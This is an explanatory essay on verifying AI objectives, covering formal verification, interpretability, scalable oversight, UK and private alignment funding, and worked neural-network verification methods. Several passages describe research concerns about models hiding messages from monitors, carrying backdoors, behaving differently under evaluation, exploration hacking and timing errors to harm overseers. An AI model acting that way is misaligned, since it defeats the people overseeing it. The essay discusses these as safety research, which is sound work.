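# Can an AI system's objectives be verified? Formal verification, interpretability and scalable oversight as research agendas

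## What it would mean to verify an AI system's objective

AI alignment research tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers and users intend, and to check that they do. Developers want evidence that a trained system serves the intended goal, and regulators and customers want evidence that does not depend on the developer's word. Researchers seek this evidence through three agendas: formal verification, which proves mathematical statements about a system; interpretability, which studies its internal workings; and scalable oversight, which uses weaker judges to supervise a stronger system. It is an open question whether any of them could certify that a large system has a stable objective, and the question is hard to discuss without fairly exact definitions of "verify" and "objective".

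### Networks and training

Most of today's leading AI systems are neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. It receives an image as the brightness of its pixels and a text as numbers that stand for pieces of words. The network is a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results along with a constant, and applies a simple function to each sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero.

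*Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) describes two neural networks small enough to work out by hand. Each passes two numbers through three neurons, the units that do the adding up. In the first network every weight is 1, −1 or 0, and a little algebra shows that it returns the larger of its two inputs. The second has weights such as 0.33 and 1.13. Given 3 and 2, it returns 3.049; given 4 and 9, 9.026; given 4 and 93, 92.79. It seems to return roughly the larger number too, but that is hard to tell even from its nine weights, and a large language model has billions.

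Developers set those weights through training rather than by hand. They run the network on examples and score its outputs, and an algorithm repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that general-purpose systems usually go through pre-training on huge collections of text, images or audio, followed by post-training, which often includes reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise the ones they don't, based on human ratings or an automatic check of, say, a maths answer. Whatever does the scoring is the training signal. The algorithm works only with outputs and scores, and developers cannot write a goal into it for the network to adopt.

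### Signal, behaviour and objective

Suppose a grower trains a network to heat a greenhouse. The network receives the thermometer reading, the weather forecast and the level in the fuel tank, and it sets the burner. The grower wants healthy plants, but their health takes months to assess, so the training signal is one point for every hour the thermometer reads between 18 and 22 degrees. After a winter of training, the score is almost perfect.

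Three different objectives would explain that record. The controller may be keeping the plants warm. It may be keeping the thermometer warm, which had the same effect while the thermometer hung among the plants. Or it may be burning each day's fuel delivery by the next morning, which would fit the record because the supplier happened to match deliveries to the cold. In March the grower hangs a lamp beside the thermometer and connects it to the controller. A controller with the second objective can now warm the thermometer with the lamp and let the plants freeze. A controller with the third burns a full delivery in the first mild week and overheats them. The grower could not have determined from the winter's record which objective the controller had.

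An objective here is the outcome that a system's behaviour serves to bring about, not the signal that developers used to train it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) separates three objectives that people often confuse: the ideal objective that the designers have in mind, the design objective that they score, and the revealed objective that best describes what the system does. The system that warms the thermometer exploits a gap between the ideal and design objectives, which researchers call specification gaming. The system that burns fuel shows a gap between the design and revealed objectives, called goal misgeneralisation, which Shah's team and others have produced in experiments.

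According to *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), developers can set the function that scores a system in training, but if training yields a system that itself searches for ways to reach some objective, they cannot directly set that objective. A system trained on reward may not have reward as its goal. *Reward is not the optimization target* uses the term "reward optimizer" only for an agent that would reliably choose getting the reward without finishing the task over finishing the task without the reward. Training may produce such an agent, but a high score in training does not show that it has.

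### The provable claim and the wanted claim

Formal verification deals in statements of one standard form, which Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, set out as follows:

> For every input x in the set X, property ψ holds of f(x).
> In symbols: ∀x ∈ X, ψ(f(x)).

Here f is the network, X is a set of inputs fixed in advance, and ψ is a condition on the output. Together X and ψ make up the specification, a precise statement of the property the system must have. The verifier, the program that does the proving, usually searches for a counterexample, an x in X for which ψ fails. If it proves that none exists, the property holds for every input in X.

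The property researchers study most is local robustness, which means that no small change to a given input changes the network's answer. For a photograph of a stop sign, X might contain every image that differs from the photograph by at most some small amount at each pixel, and ψ would require "stop sign" to remain the top answer. A specification for the greenhouse controller could require the burner to be off whenever the thermometer reads above 30 degrees.

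What people want to know about an AI system has a different shape:

> The system pursues goal G in every situation and will go on doing so.

The first obstacle is the lack of a formal G. Bollig points out that even "this classifier recognises dogs" is hard to prove, since somebody would have to define mathematically when a picture shows a dog, and anyone who could do that would probably not need the network. Goals are even harder to formalise, because a specification has to pick one meaning of what the user intended. Großmann (2026) observes in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* that people who ask whether a system did what its user intended may mean the explicit instruction, the broader goal behind it, the consequence the user expected, or an outcome the user would have endorsed.

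Many goals also concern the world outside the network. Here f(x) is only a burner setting, which does not by itself determine whether the plants are warm. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) therefore distinguishes claims that relate inputs to outputs from claims that relate inputs to outcomes. Claims about outcomes need a world model, a mathematical description of how the system's outputs affect its surroundings. Even with a world model, a condition on f(x) cannot establish which goal the system "pursues", because two controllers can keep the plants warm on every input in X for different reasons.

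Next, X would have to cover every situation that arises in real use, and nobody knows how to write down that set. For the greenhouse, the set of all thermometer readings from −20 to 50 degrees would not be enough, because the lamp changes how the readings relate to the plants while keeping them inside X. For a language model, X can be defined as all texts up to a certain length. The difficulty is then again in specifying ψ, which must separate acceptable replies from unacceptable ones for every text in the set.

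The standard claim also leaves out time, since it concerns one function with one fixed set of weights. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) treats this static case separately, as a fixed system evaluated once against a single property. Logicians can include time to some extent by proving statements such as "whenever the temperature passes the threshold, it soon falls back below it", though Bollig notes that such specifications are particularly hard to verify. The system itself can also change. Developers often keep fine-tuning a model after its release, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, and each round yields a new f to which the old proof may not apply. The goal may also change. Großmann argues that widely used AI systems can shift the preferences by which people later judge them.

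### Tests, statistical evidence and proofs

A test runs the system on one input and compares the result with what it should be. The three pairs of numbers that Bollig gives for the second network amount to three tests, and the network passes all of them if an error of about 0.2 is tolerable. But given −3 and −2, the network returns 0.07 instead of −2, the larger number. All three sums in the middle layer are negative, so ReLU sets them to zero and only a final constant remains. A tester who tried only positive numbers would not have found this error.

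Statistical evidence comes from many tests and supports a claim about how often a system fails. Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in. One might conclude that the car probably fails less than once per million miles, but this is generous. If failures occur at random, a car that averages one failure per million miles still has about a 37 per cent chance of driving a million miles without one. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the test rules out only rates above roughly three failures per million miles. The inference also assumes that future roads resemble the test roads. Dalrymple and colleagues note that human drivers may start to drive more aggressively around such cars once they are used to them. The assumption is even less reliable for a system that can recognise a test and behave differently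 during it.

A proof covers every input in X, including those that nobody tried. For the second small network, let X be all pairs of numbers between 0 and 10. This square divides into three regions, depending on which middle neurons are at zero, and the output follows a linear formula in each, so the largest error must lie at a corner of one of the regions. Checking the corners shows that the output never differs from the larger input by more than 0.853, and that the largest error occurs when the first input is 10 and the second is 0. The proof covers infinitely many inputs, but not the pair −3 and −2, which lies outside X.

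Researchers judge verifiers by soundness and completeness. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved, and complete if it always reaches an answer, given enough time. Many practical verifiers are sound but incomplete, so they sometimes return "unknown", which is inconvenient but safe. An unsound verifier is no basis for certification, and soundness is easy to lose. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) explains that verifiers treat a network as computing with exact real numbers, while computers round. In double-precision arithmetic, for example, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ gives 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 gives 1. Szász's team built networks whose behaviour changed with details of the hardware and software, such as the order of operations, and every verifier they tried missed the change.

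A proof can also serve as a certificate, an object that a third party can check to confirm that a system meets its specification. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that finding a proof may take enormous computing power, but a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough to check one. A regulator would then not need to understand the network or trust the program that found the proof, but would still have to read the specification and agree that it is the right one.

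The boundary between evidence and proof is not perfectly sharp, since one can prove that the probability of failure is below some figure. Dalrymple's team rate verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10. Ad-hoc tests are at level 1, automated attack tools are around the middle, sound bounds on the probability of failure are at 9, and proofs that a human can read and check are at 10. Only the top three levels count as strong guarantees.

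### Four things to check

Engineers who certify other dangerous machinery seldom rely on watching it run. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) argue that testing alone cannot give very high confidence in a system, and that assurance also requires thoroughly understanding how the system is designed and works internally. For a trained network, this means there are several different things to examine.

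One thing to verify is the training signal. Before training, the grower can check whether the system really earns points for keeping plants warm, and might put more thermometers among the leaves. A better signal removes some incentives to game it, but would not rule out the fuel-burning system, which also received the maximum score.

Tests, statistical methods and most existing proofs examine a system's input-output behaviour. They can reveal violations and can sometimes rule them out for a stated set of inputs. In *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, Santos-Grueiro (2026) argues that finite behavioural testing cannot generally identify which objective produced the behaviour. If a system can detect cues that it is being evaluated, good conduct only narrows the candidates to a class of objectives that all produce good behaviour under evaluation but may lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

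A third target is the internal mechanism, meaning the quantity inside the network that drives the burner. This could be an estimate of the plants' temperature, the bare thermometer reading, or the fuel level. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) combines this kind of check with behavioural ones, because a system with misaligned goals could behave well whenever that served those goals. But *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that neither behaviour nor internal states allow an objective measurement of whether a system has goals.

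Finally, verifying an objective can mean checking whether it stays the same over time, for example whether a controller that keeps the plants warm today will still do so after more training, with new equipment, or in a building nobody anticipated.

### The three agendas

Formal verification seeks a mathematical proof that a system meets a specification for every input in a stated set, whereas testing covers only a sample of those inputs. When researchers apply formal verification directly to a network, they check the network's input-output behaviour.

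Interpretability is the study of what a network's internal computations represent and do. Shah and colleagues hope it would let developers select models that produce good outputs for good reasons, though they add that training might then yield a model that deceives the interpretability tools as well.

Scalable oversight covers methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than their judges. One method is debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a less capable judge, and each earns reward for exposing flaws in the other's case. Oversight checks behaviour, and it also improves the training signal when the judge's verdicts are used in training.

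All three examine the current version of a system. A claim about a later version needs either a new check or a separate argument that the objective will not have changed.

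## What publicly funded alignment programmes put first

Britain runs two public programmes relevant to verifying an AI system's objective, with rather different priorities. The AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models, leans towards theory. It pays mathematicians, economists and psychologists to work out when training and supervision would produce a trustworthy system. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, funds tools for proving that software and control systems made with AI meet a specification. Neither programme aims to certify the objective of an existing large model, though some of the institute's research questions come close.

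### The Alignment Project

The AI Security Institute launched its grant fund, the Alignment Project, on 30 July 2025 with a little over £15 million. Universities, non-profits and companies could apply, typically for between £50,000 and £1 million, and could also receive computing time and specialist help, according to the institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. It received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. The institute shortlisted 101 and funded 60.

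By the time Britain's Alignment Project fund announced its awards in February 2026, new partners had raised the total to £27 million, or about £450,000 per project. The AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project* lists ARIA, the research funder UK Research and Innovation, and the Canadian and Australian AI safety institutes among the backers. Canada and Australia therefore support alignment research partly through a fund that Britain runs. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and several philanthropies and investors also contribute. In the United States, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for work on interpretability, control and robustness. Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* noted that the British fund launched a week after this call for similar funding.

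The Alignment Project supports research on how to stop AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even if they attempt them, which researchers call AI control, and on how to design systems that do not attempt such actions. Only the second concerns objectives. A monitor that blocks dangerous actions works whatever the system is trying to achieve, so control appeals to people who doubt that anyone will soon be able to read a system's objective reliably.

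Three projects show the range of work being funded. LawZero, a non-profit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system in which one component proposes hypotheses and another checks them. The two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning, and LawZero trains the checker to have as little agency as possible. Dirk Bergemann at Yale, Stephen Morris at MIT and their colleagues are applying the economics of incentives and information to AI systems, including to the question of what a system should remember or forget. At Stanford, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli are testing a training algorithm whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. Developers can rarely predict which of many possible solutions training will reach, and the team hopes to make the outcome easier to predict and eventually to steer.

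### The fields on the agenda

The institute arranges its research questions by academic discipline, roughly from the most theoretical to the most empirical. *The Alignment Project Research Agenda* says the institute deliberately chose areas that the AI safety community underrates. Some fields get many more questions than others. *Our priority research areas* explains that these differences mostly reflect what the institute's staff and collaborators had already worked on, and are not a ranking.

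Complexity theorists study how much computation a problem requires. In *Computational Complexity Theory*, the institute asks them when a weak supervisor can reliably check a stronger system, when this is provably impossible, and how large the error can get. Many of the questions concern debate, but others are more general. For instance, an AI system might support a claim with ten pieces of evidence that all trace back to one source, and a judge who treats them as independent will be far too confident. The institute also wants a theory of "heuristic arguments", which a machine could check but would fall short of proof. They might support a careful estimate of how often a system fails when a proof isn't feasible.

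The questions in *Information Theory and Cryptography* are about what a system can hide. A model could encode messages in innocent-looking text, so that a person monitoring its written reasoning would miss them. A network can also contain a backdoor, which makes it behave differently when its input contains a particular trigger. Cryptographers have constructed undetectable backdoors, but only in networks with a special algebraic structure, and the institute asks whether a more general method exists. Such a method would make it harder to certify a finished network by inspecting it.

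Learning theory comes closest to the problem of the greenhouse controller, whose winter record fitted several objectives. The institute's *Learning Theory* explains that the training algorithm, the architecture and other design choices determine which of the many functions that fit the training examples a network learns. The institute asks whether researchers could reconstruct a network's internal objective from saved versions of the network and its training records. It also asks whether some measurable statistic could reveal an objective that a model is concealing, and whether theorists can put an upper limit on how fast further training erodes a model's safety constraints. These questions are close to a request for a certificate of a stable objective. The institute lists them all as new and knows of no prior work on them.

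Economists have long studied how employers can get good work from people whose knowledge and options they cannot see. In *Economic Theory and Game Theory*, the institute cites a 2015 result by Carroll: if the employer doesn't know what the worker can do, a simple contract that pays a fixed share of the output is best. But the proof assumes that the worker has no option, such as sabotage, that would severely harm the employer. Nobody should assume this about a very capable AI system, so the institute wants to know what arrangement is best without that assumption. AI systems also differ from the workers economists usually study in that a developer can change their preferences through training, and a system that knows this may act to avoid the change.

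*Probabilistic Methods* is mainly about rare failures. A system that means to evade supervision may misbehave only in the few cases where its supervisors wouldn't notice, and random tests are unlikely to include those cases. The institute therefore asks for ways to estimate the probability of events too rare to find by sampling. It also seeks ways to make a model's reasoning partly formal, for example by numbering its claims and defining key terms, so that people could check it more easily even before anyone could translate it fully into logic.

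All methods that rely on human judges inherit their mistakes, and errors that many people share do not cancel out when more people vote. *Cognitive Science*, from the AI Security Institute, proposes experiments on whether judges do better when they discuss a case or take more time, and on whether it helps to give more weight to confident answers. Elsewhere, the institute lists contested values and limited attention among the bottlenecks in human supervision.

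The agenda also includes more familiar empirical work. In *Interpretability*, the institute prioritises detecting lies from a model's internal activity, but warns that a detector may stop working once developers train a model against it. It also notes that researchers rely heavily on the words a model is processing to label its internal features, and that it is unclear what they would do with a model that reasons at length without words. In *Benchmark Design and Evaluation*, the institute asks for tests that measure whether oversight works on tasks people struggle to judge. Another heading covers guarantees in reinforcement learning.

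### Why the institute favours theory

In *UK AISI's Alignment Team*, the institute's alignment team doubts that experiments on current models can give enough assurance about much more capable ones. It also thinks that full formal verification may be too hard. Its compromise is an "asymptotic guarantee", a proof that a training process will yield a system that meets its specification if the process has enough resources, such as good human data, training time and network capacity.

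Such a proof would usually cover all but a small fraction ε of cases. If ε is one in a million, a system that answers a hundred million questions a day will give about a hundred bad answers daily. If these errors are random, most will probably do little damage. But a system that could choose when to err might do so on the hundred questions where a bad answer matters most, and the guarantee would still hold. The AI Security Institute hopes that interpretability can help by ruling out hidden structure in the remaining errors that a system could use against its overseers.

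The theorems also describe a training game in which every player has found its best strategy, and it must still be shown that real training reaches that point. A model might prevent this by holding back its best answers so that training never reinforces them, which researchers call exploration hacking. Standard learning theory gives conditions under which training will come close to the optimum, but only for convex problems, in which every downhill path leads to the lowest point. Training a neural network is not a convex problem. The institute's team concedes that it is far from being able to base a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for its use, on such guarantees.

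So the theory is no closer to certifying a real system than interpretability is. The team makes a stronger case that theory can draw more researchers into alignment. It broke proposals down into parts and found many well-defined problems that specialists could tackle in parallel without first learning the whole field. It estimated that the problems already known are enough for ten times as many theorists to work on alignment. Grants are a fairly good way to persuade specialists who have never thought about AI safety, such as complexity theorists, to start on these problems.

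Some of the fund's advisers go further. The AI Security Institute quotes the computer scientist Andrea Lincoln, who argues that provable guarantees are the right goal when a solution has to withstand optimisation pressure, meaning a capable system searching for gaps in the solution. Shafi Goldwasser, whose work on undetectable backdoors appears in the agenda, gives the similar reason that AI is an attractive target for attackers.

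### The second round

Ministers promised a second round for the summer of 2026 in the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, published as the first awards came out. The round did not open on schedule. By August the institute said on the project's website that it had closed applications and was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. It gave no reason there.

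HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced an additional £120 million for the institute itself on 24 October, more than four times the size of the Alignment Project. The Treasury said the money was for testing new AI systems, researching their capabilities and risks, and developing technical standards, and did not mention alignment grants. Some of the research money could still reach outside academics, but the stated priority is to find out what models can do and to set standards for them, which is a different task from proving what their objectives are.

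### Safeguarded AI's change of direction

ARIA began its Safeguarded AI programme in mid-2024 and plans to end it in late 2027. Its £59 million budget was nearly four times the Alignment Project's initial budget. The programme started from ideas close to those of Dalrymple and colleagues, who proposed combining a world model, a specification and a verifier. In *Safeguarded AI* (2026), its director, Nora Ammann, recalls that the programme originally aimed to show that the most advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical settings under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifiable framework that controls what the AI may do.

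Ammann gives two reasons for changing course. AI progress was faster than ARIA had expected, so the agency cancelled its machine learning strand and moved the £18 million it had set aside for fine-tuning models into tools for formal modelling and proof, presumably because general models would soon overtake the specialised ones. ARIA also came to see timely international agreement on gatekeepers as less likely, so it turned to making society more resilient. Neither reason shows that guarantees for deployed AI are impossible.

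The revised programme responds to the problem that AI agents write software much faster than people can check it. Ammann gives the example of a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit that Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt on its own, which would have taken engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. ARIA wants agents to supply proofs with their code. Its theorists are working on a common mathematical language for systems that combine software, physical processes, chance and neural networks. A specification in this language might, for example, limit how much a system can raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. Other teams are designing a database that many agents can work on at once and that can refuse new entries without a valid proof.

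People still have to judge whether a specification is the right one, so ARIA also funds work on helping them write and audit specifications, and on who should decide how much risk is acceptable. A regulator who receives a proof from a company needs assurance that it applies to the system actually in use, and the company may want to provide that assurance without revealing trade secrets. Ammann thinks existing cryptography only partly solves this problem.

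The first applications are in cybersecurity, where there is a precedent. In HACMS, an earlier public programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, formally verified software withstood sustained attacks on real systems, including a manned helicopter. Such proofs have taken far more work as systems grew, but ARIA expects AI to change that. Later applications may include energy grids, transport, medical devices and scientific models. ARIA's *Funded projects* now lists the programme under the heading "Trust Everything, Everywhere"; in May 2026 the heading was still "Mathematics for Safe AI".

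ARIA mostly wants to prove properties of the things AI makes. If the specification is right and the proof is valid, the aims of the agent that wrote the code matter less. The work also covers neural networks, but mainly as parts of a larger system, such as the controller of a power grid. Although this is the British programme most committed to proof, it does not remove the question of objectives, because it still partly trusts the models to behave well. Ammann acknowledges that how much help ARIA can get from AI agents depends on how aligned and reliable they are, and the programme keeps under review whether to assume that leading models will remain reasonably steerable through 2030.

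### Why governments pay for this

A theorem about when supervision works is a public good because, once it is published, every developer can use it, including those who paid nothing. Each company therefore has reason to underinvest in such research and to concentrate on methods that improve its own next model. ARIA acts on this by making the tools it funds open-source or permissively licensed by default, and it selects programmes whose goals are unlikely to be met without its help.

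Companies also accept part of the argument. OpenAI gave the Alignment Project £5.6 million ($7.5 million). It wrote in *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that it wanted to support ideas from outside the leading labs. British ministers add a commercial argument, that people and firms will be slow to adopt systems they do not trust.

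Public funders can also hedge. The institute says it is very uncertain whether existing approaches will succeed, and it invites "moonshot" proposals for entirely different ways to build advanced AI. Spreading £27 million over 60 projects makes sense if nobody knows which agenda will work, though it means no single project gets very much. ARIA contributes to the same fund while running its own programme on proofs, so Britain is funding several agendas at once.

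### Small sums, slow grants and company money

Critics complained about the size of the fund from the start. *Notes on UK AISI Alignment Project*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, said £15 million did not seem huge and was presumably less than the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety each year. But for technical alignment alone, Transformer counted about $12 million in Open Philanthropy grants in the previous year, less than the new British fund's equivalent of $20 million. The UK government gave the institute's earlier Challenge Fund £5 million, with a limit of £200,000 per project, for research on protecting critical systems and preventing misuse.

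The grants were also slow. Applications closed on 10 September 2025, and the institute planned to tell applicants the outcome by mid-November. The public announcement came on 20 February 2026, more than five months after the deadline. Grantees normally receive payment monthly in arrears, after reporting on milestones. A large university can manage that, but a new non-profit with no reserves may struggle to hire anyone.

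The institute's dependence on AI companies is harder to fix. OpenAI supplied about a fifth of the Alignment Project's money, and Anthropic and Amazon Web Services provided computing resources. Under the application guidance, each funder could score proposals by its own criteria. This does not show that any company steered the choices, and the final panel was independent of the staff who had helped applicants. But a company that will one day need certificates for its models is an awkward sponsor for research on whether such certificates mean anything. The institute's own work also relies on priority access to the companies' best models. The government's new AI biosecurity laboratory will similarly depend on OpenAI and Anthropic for up to £200 million in model credits.

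### Resolution's private grant

A private grant has since changed the scale of the field. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the non-profit Resolution says the grant consists of a base of $108 million and a further $52 million that depends on its hiring and computing needs. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, describes the grant as its largest ever for AI safety. Geoffrey Irving, who was the AI Security Institute's chief scientist when the Alignment Project began, leads Resolution, which is a new organisation.

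At the exchange rate that Transformer used in 2025, the full grant is worth about £120 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's budget for all 60 projects. It was confirmed six weeks after the first conversation, which shows that the long wait is not inherent in funding this sort of research. The comparison is a little unfair to the government, since a donor that already believes in one team can move faster than a public body that has to review 800 applicants it doesn't know. An open competition also finds people whom no donor knows.

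Resolution will work on much the same theory as the institute, alongside rigorous experiments. It argues for concentrating the money because AI developers have large teams, short feedback loops and plenty of computing power, while most alignment theorists work at the pace of a university. It wants to put many researchers in close contact and pay them well above academic rates. It also plans to use AI systems for part of the reasoning, because they can now make real progress on theoretical problems and there are more ways to check an answer in theory than when pursuing benchmark scores. It would also treat evidence of why alignment is hard as a research result.

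Resolution is still not independent of the AI companies. It will spend part of the grant on AI models to do the reasoning, and it expects that future philanthropy may come from the OpenAI Foundation and from fortunes made when Anthropic goes public. It also has only one funder for now, which is a separate risk.

Its arrival weakens the argument that public grants are needed because nobody else will pay for theory. A government with limited money might now do better to support researchers outside large private teams, and to fund work where independence from developers matters most, such as testing models and deciding what a certificate must contain. Britain's extra £120 million for testing and standards fits this division fairly well, although the Treasury did not justify it on those grounds.

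| Programme | Money | Priorities | What the funders or researchers want to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment Project, led by the AI Security Institute, first awards in 2026 | £27 million | Theory of training and oversight, human judgement, interpretability, AI control | That a way of training or supervising AI leads to honest and safe behaviour, often with a small error rate |
| Safeguarded AI, run by ARIA, 2024 to 2027 | £59 million | Tools for proofs by AI agents, with cybersecurity as the first application | That software, hardware and control systems meet their specifications |
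| Extra funding for the AI Security Institute, October 2026 | £120 million | Testing, research and technical standards | What new AI systems can do and which risks they pose |
| Challenge Fund of the AI Security Institute | £5 million | Protection of critical systems, prevention of misuse | That AI systems resist failure and misuse |
| Resolution, funded by Coefficient Giving | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment theory with AI assistance, rigorous experiments | That alignment methods deserve high confidence, or why they do not |

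## The case for proving properties of the network itself

An early prototype of ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones, used 45 neural networks to turn sensor readings about a nearby aircraft into advice to hold course or turn. Engineers can simulate millions of encounters, but speeds and angles vary continuously, so there are always untested encounters between the tested ones. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved statements about these networks that hold for every encounter in a specified range, tested or not. For example, they proved that the advice is always "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is far enough away, and never "clear of conflict" if it is close and on a collision course.

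The main argument for verification is that it covers the inputs that testing misses. Automated attacks, which search for bad inputs by following the network's gradients, are better than random tests, but a failed attack doesn't prove that there are no bad inputs. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes test problems in which researchers deliberately hid violations that standard attacks struggle to find. A sound verifier cannot declare such a network safe. A failed proof can also be useful. For one ACAS Xu property, Katz's team found an input on which the network disagreed with the lookup table it was supposed to reproduce, which gave the developers a specific error to fix by retraining.

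### Interval bounds

A network with two inputs and two neurons is enough to show how a verifier works. Let x₁ and x₂ each lie between −1 and 1, and let

> z₁ = x₁ + x₂
> z₂ = x₁ − x₂
> output = ReLU(z₁) + ReLU(z₂)

The property to prove is that the output is at most 2.5. This is true because the output never exceeds 2, but the verifier has to prove it without trying every input.

The cheapest method is interval bound propagation. The verifier starts with the lowest and highest value of each input and computes the lowest and highest value each neuron could take, one layer at a time. For a layer that computes y = Wx + b from inputs between l and u, Vorobyov and Ilyushin give the formula as

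> lowest y = W⁺l + W⁻u + b
> highest y = W⁺u + W⁻l + b

W⁺ contains the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. The formula pairs them this way because a weighted sum is smallest when inputs with positive weights are low and inputs with negative weights are high. For z₂, the weights are 1 and −1, so its lowest value is 1 × (−1) + (−1) × 1 = −2, and its highest is 2. z₁ has the same range. ReLU turns a range of −2 to 2 into 0 to 2, so the output is at most 2 + 2 = 4.

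That bound is correct but too loose to prove the property, so the verifier would have to return "unknown". The output could be 4 only if z₁ and z₂ were both 2, but z₁ reaches 2 only when x₂ is 1, and z₂ only when x₂ is −1. The method misses this conflict because it bounds each neuron separately, ignoring that both depend on the same x₂.

In deep networks, these errors multiply. Vorobyov and Ilyushin replaced some of the tighter bounds inside a network with intervals. This moved the final bounds by about 4 to 6 units in a small four-layer network and by 750 or more in a six-layer one.

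### Linear bounds

A verifier can do better by keeping each bound as a formula in the original inputs. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* introduced a method called CROWN, which encloses each neuron's activation function between two straight lines. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (2018) covers several activation functions, including ReLU. If the input z of a ReLU lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, then

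> λz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), for any λ from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so ReLU(z) ≤ z/2 + 1. Applying this to both neurons gives

> output ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1 + (x₁ − x₂)/2 + 1 = x₁ + 2 ≤ 3.

Now x₂ cancels out, as it should, and the bound falls from 4 to 3. In a deeper network, CROWN works backwards from the output and replaces one layer of ReLUs at a time until only the original inputs remain.

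A neuron needs this approximation only if its input can be both positive and negative. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (Athavale, Teuber and colleagues, 2026) works through the same small network with inputs between 0 and 1. In that range x₁ + x₂ is never negative, so the first ReLU leaves it unchanged and only the second needs approximating. A neuron whose input never changes sign is called stable, and a network is easier to verify when more of its neurons are stable.

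The slope λ of the lower line can be chosen freely, and a method called α-CROWN searches for the best slope for each neuron by making small adjustments, as training does. Suppose the property were that the output never falls below −0.5. If λ is 1 for both neurons, the lower bound is 2x₁, which can be as low as −2. If λ is ½, the bound is x₁, which can be as low as −1. If λ is 0, the bound is 0, which proves the property. Better slopes don't help prove the original property, because the upper bound in this network uses only the upper lines, which l and u determine completely. In deeper networks they often improve upper bounds too, since a negative weight turns a lower bound on one neuron into an upper bound on the next.

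Some verifiers use shapes called zonotopes instead. A zonotope has a centre and a list of directions, and contains every point reachable from the centre by moving along each direction by an amount between −1 and 1. In the example, x₁ = ε₁ and x₂ = ε₂, where each ε is one of these amounts. Multiplying by weights and adding keeps the description exact. For a ReLU whose input z may be negative or positive, *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* (Debbas, Goubault and Putot, 2026) gives the standard rule: multiply z by λ = u/(u − l), then add μ = −ul/(2(u − l)) and a new term με to allow for the error. Here λ and μ are both ½, so ReLU(z₁) becomes ½(ε₁ + ε₂) + ½ + ½ε₃. After the same step for z₂, the output is ε₁ + ½ε₃ + ½ε₄ + 1, which lies between −1 and 3. The upper limit matches CROWN's, but the lower one allows negative outputs that the network cannot produce. Adding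 constraints to the zonotope can exclude these, but the verifier then has to solve linear programs, which takes longer.

### Splitting into cases

The bound of 3 is still too high because the line z/2 + 1 lies well above the ReLU near z = 0, where the ReLU gives 0 and the line gives 1. If the verifier treats positive and negative z separately, each half of the ReLU is itself a straight line and needs no approximation. Two neurons make four cases:

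| Sign of x₁ + x₂ | Sign of x₁ − x₂ | Output | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive or zero | Positive or zero | 2x₁ | 2 |
| Positive or zero | Negative or zero | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Positive or zero | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative or zero | Negative or zero | 0 | 0 |

Every input falls into at least one of these cases, and the output is at most 2 in each, which proves the property.

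A verifier that uses branch and bound splits on one neuron at a time, computes new bounds, and continues only where they are still inconclusive. If z₁ is negative or zero, the output is just ReLU(z₂), which is at most 2, so that branch is finished. If z₁ is positive or zero, the best linear bound is still 3, so the verifier has to split on z₂ as well. This takes three cases instead of four. The saving is small here but can be enormous in a network with hundreds of neurons.

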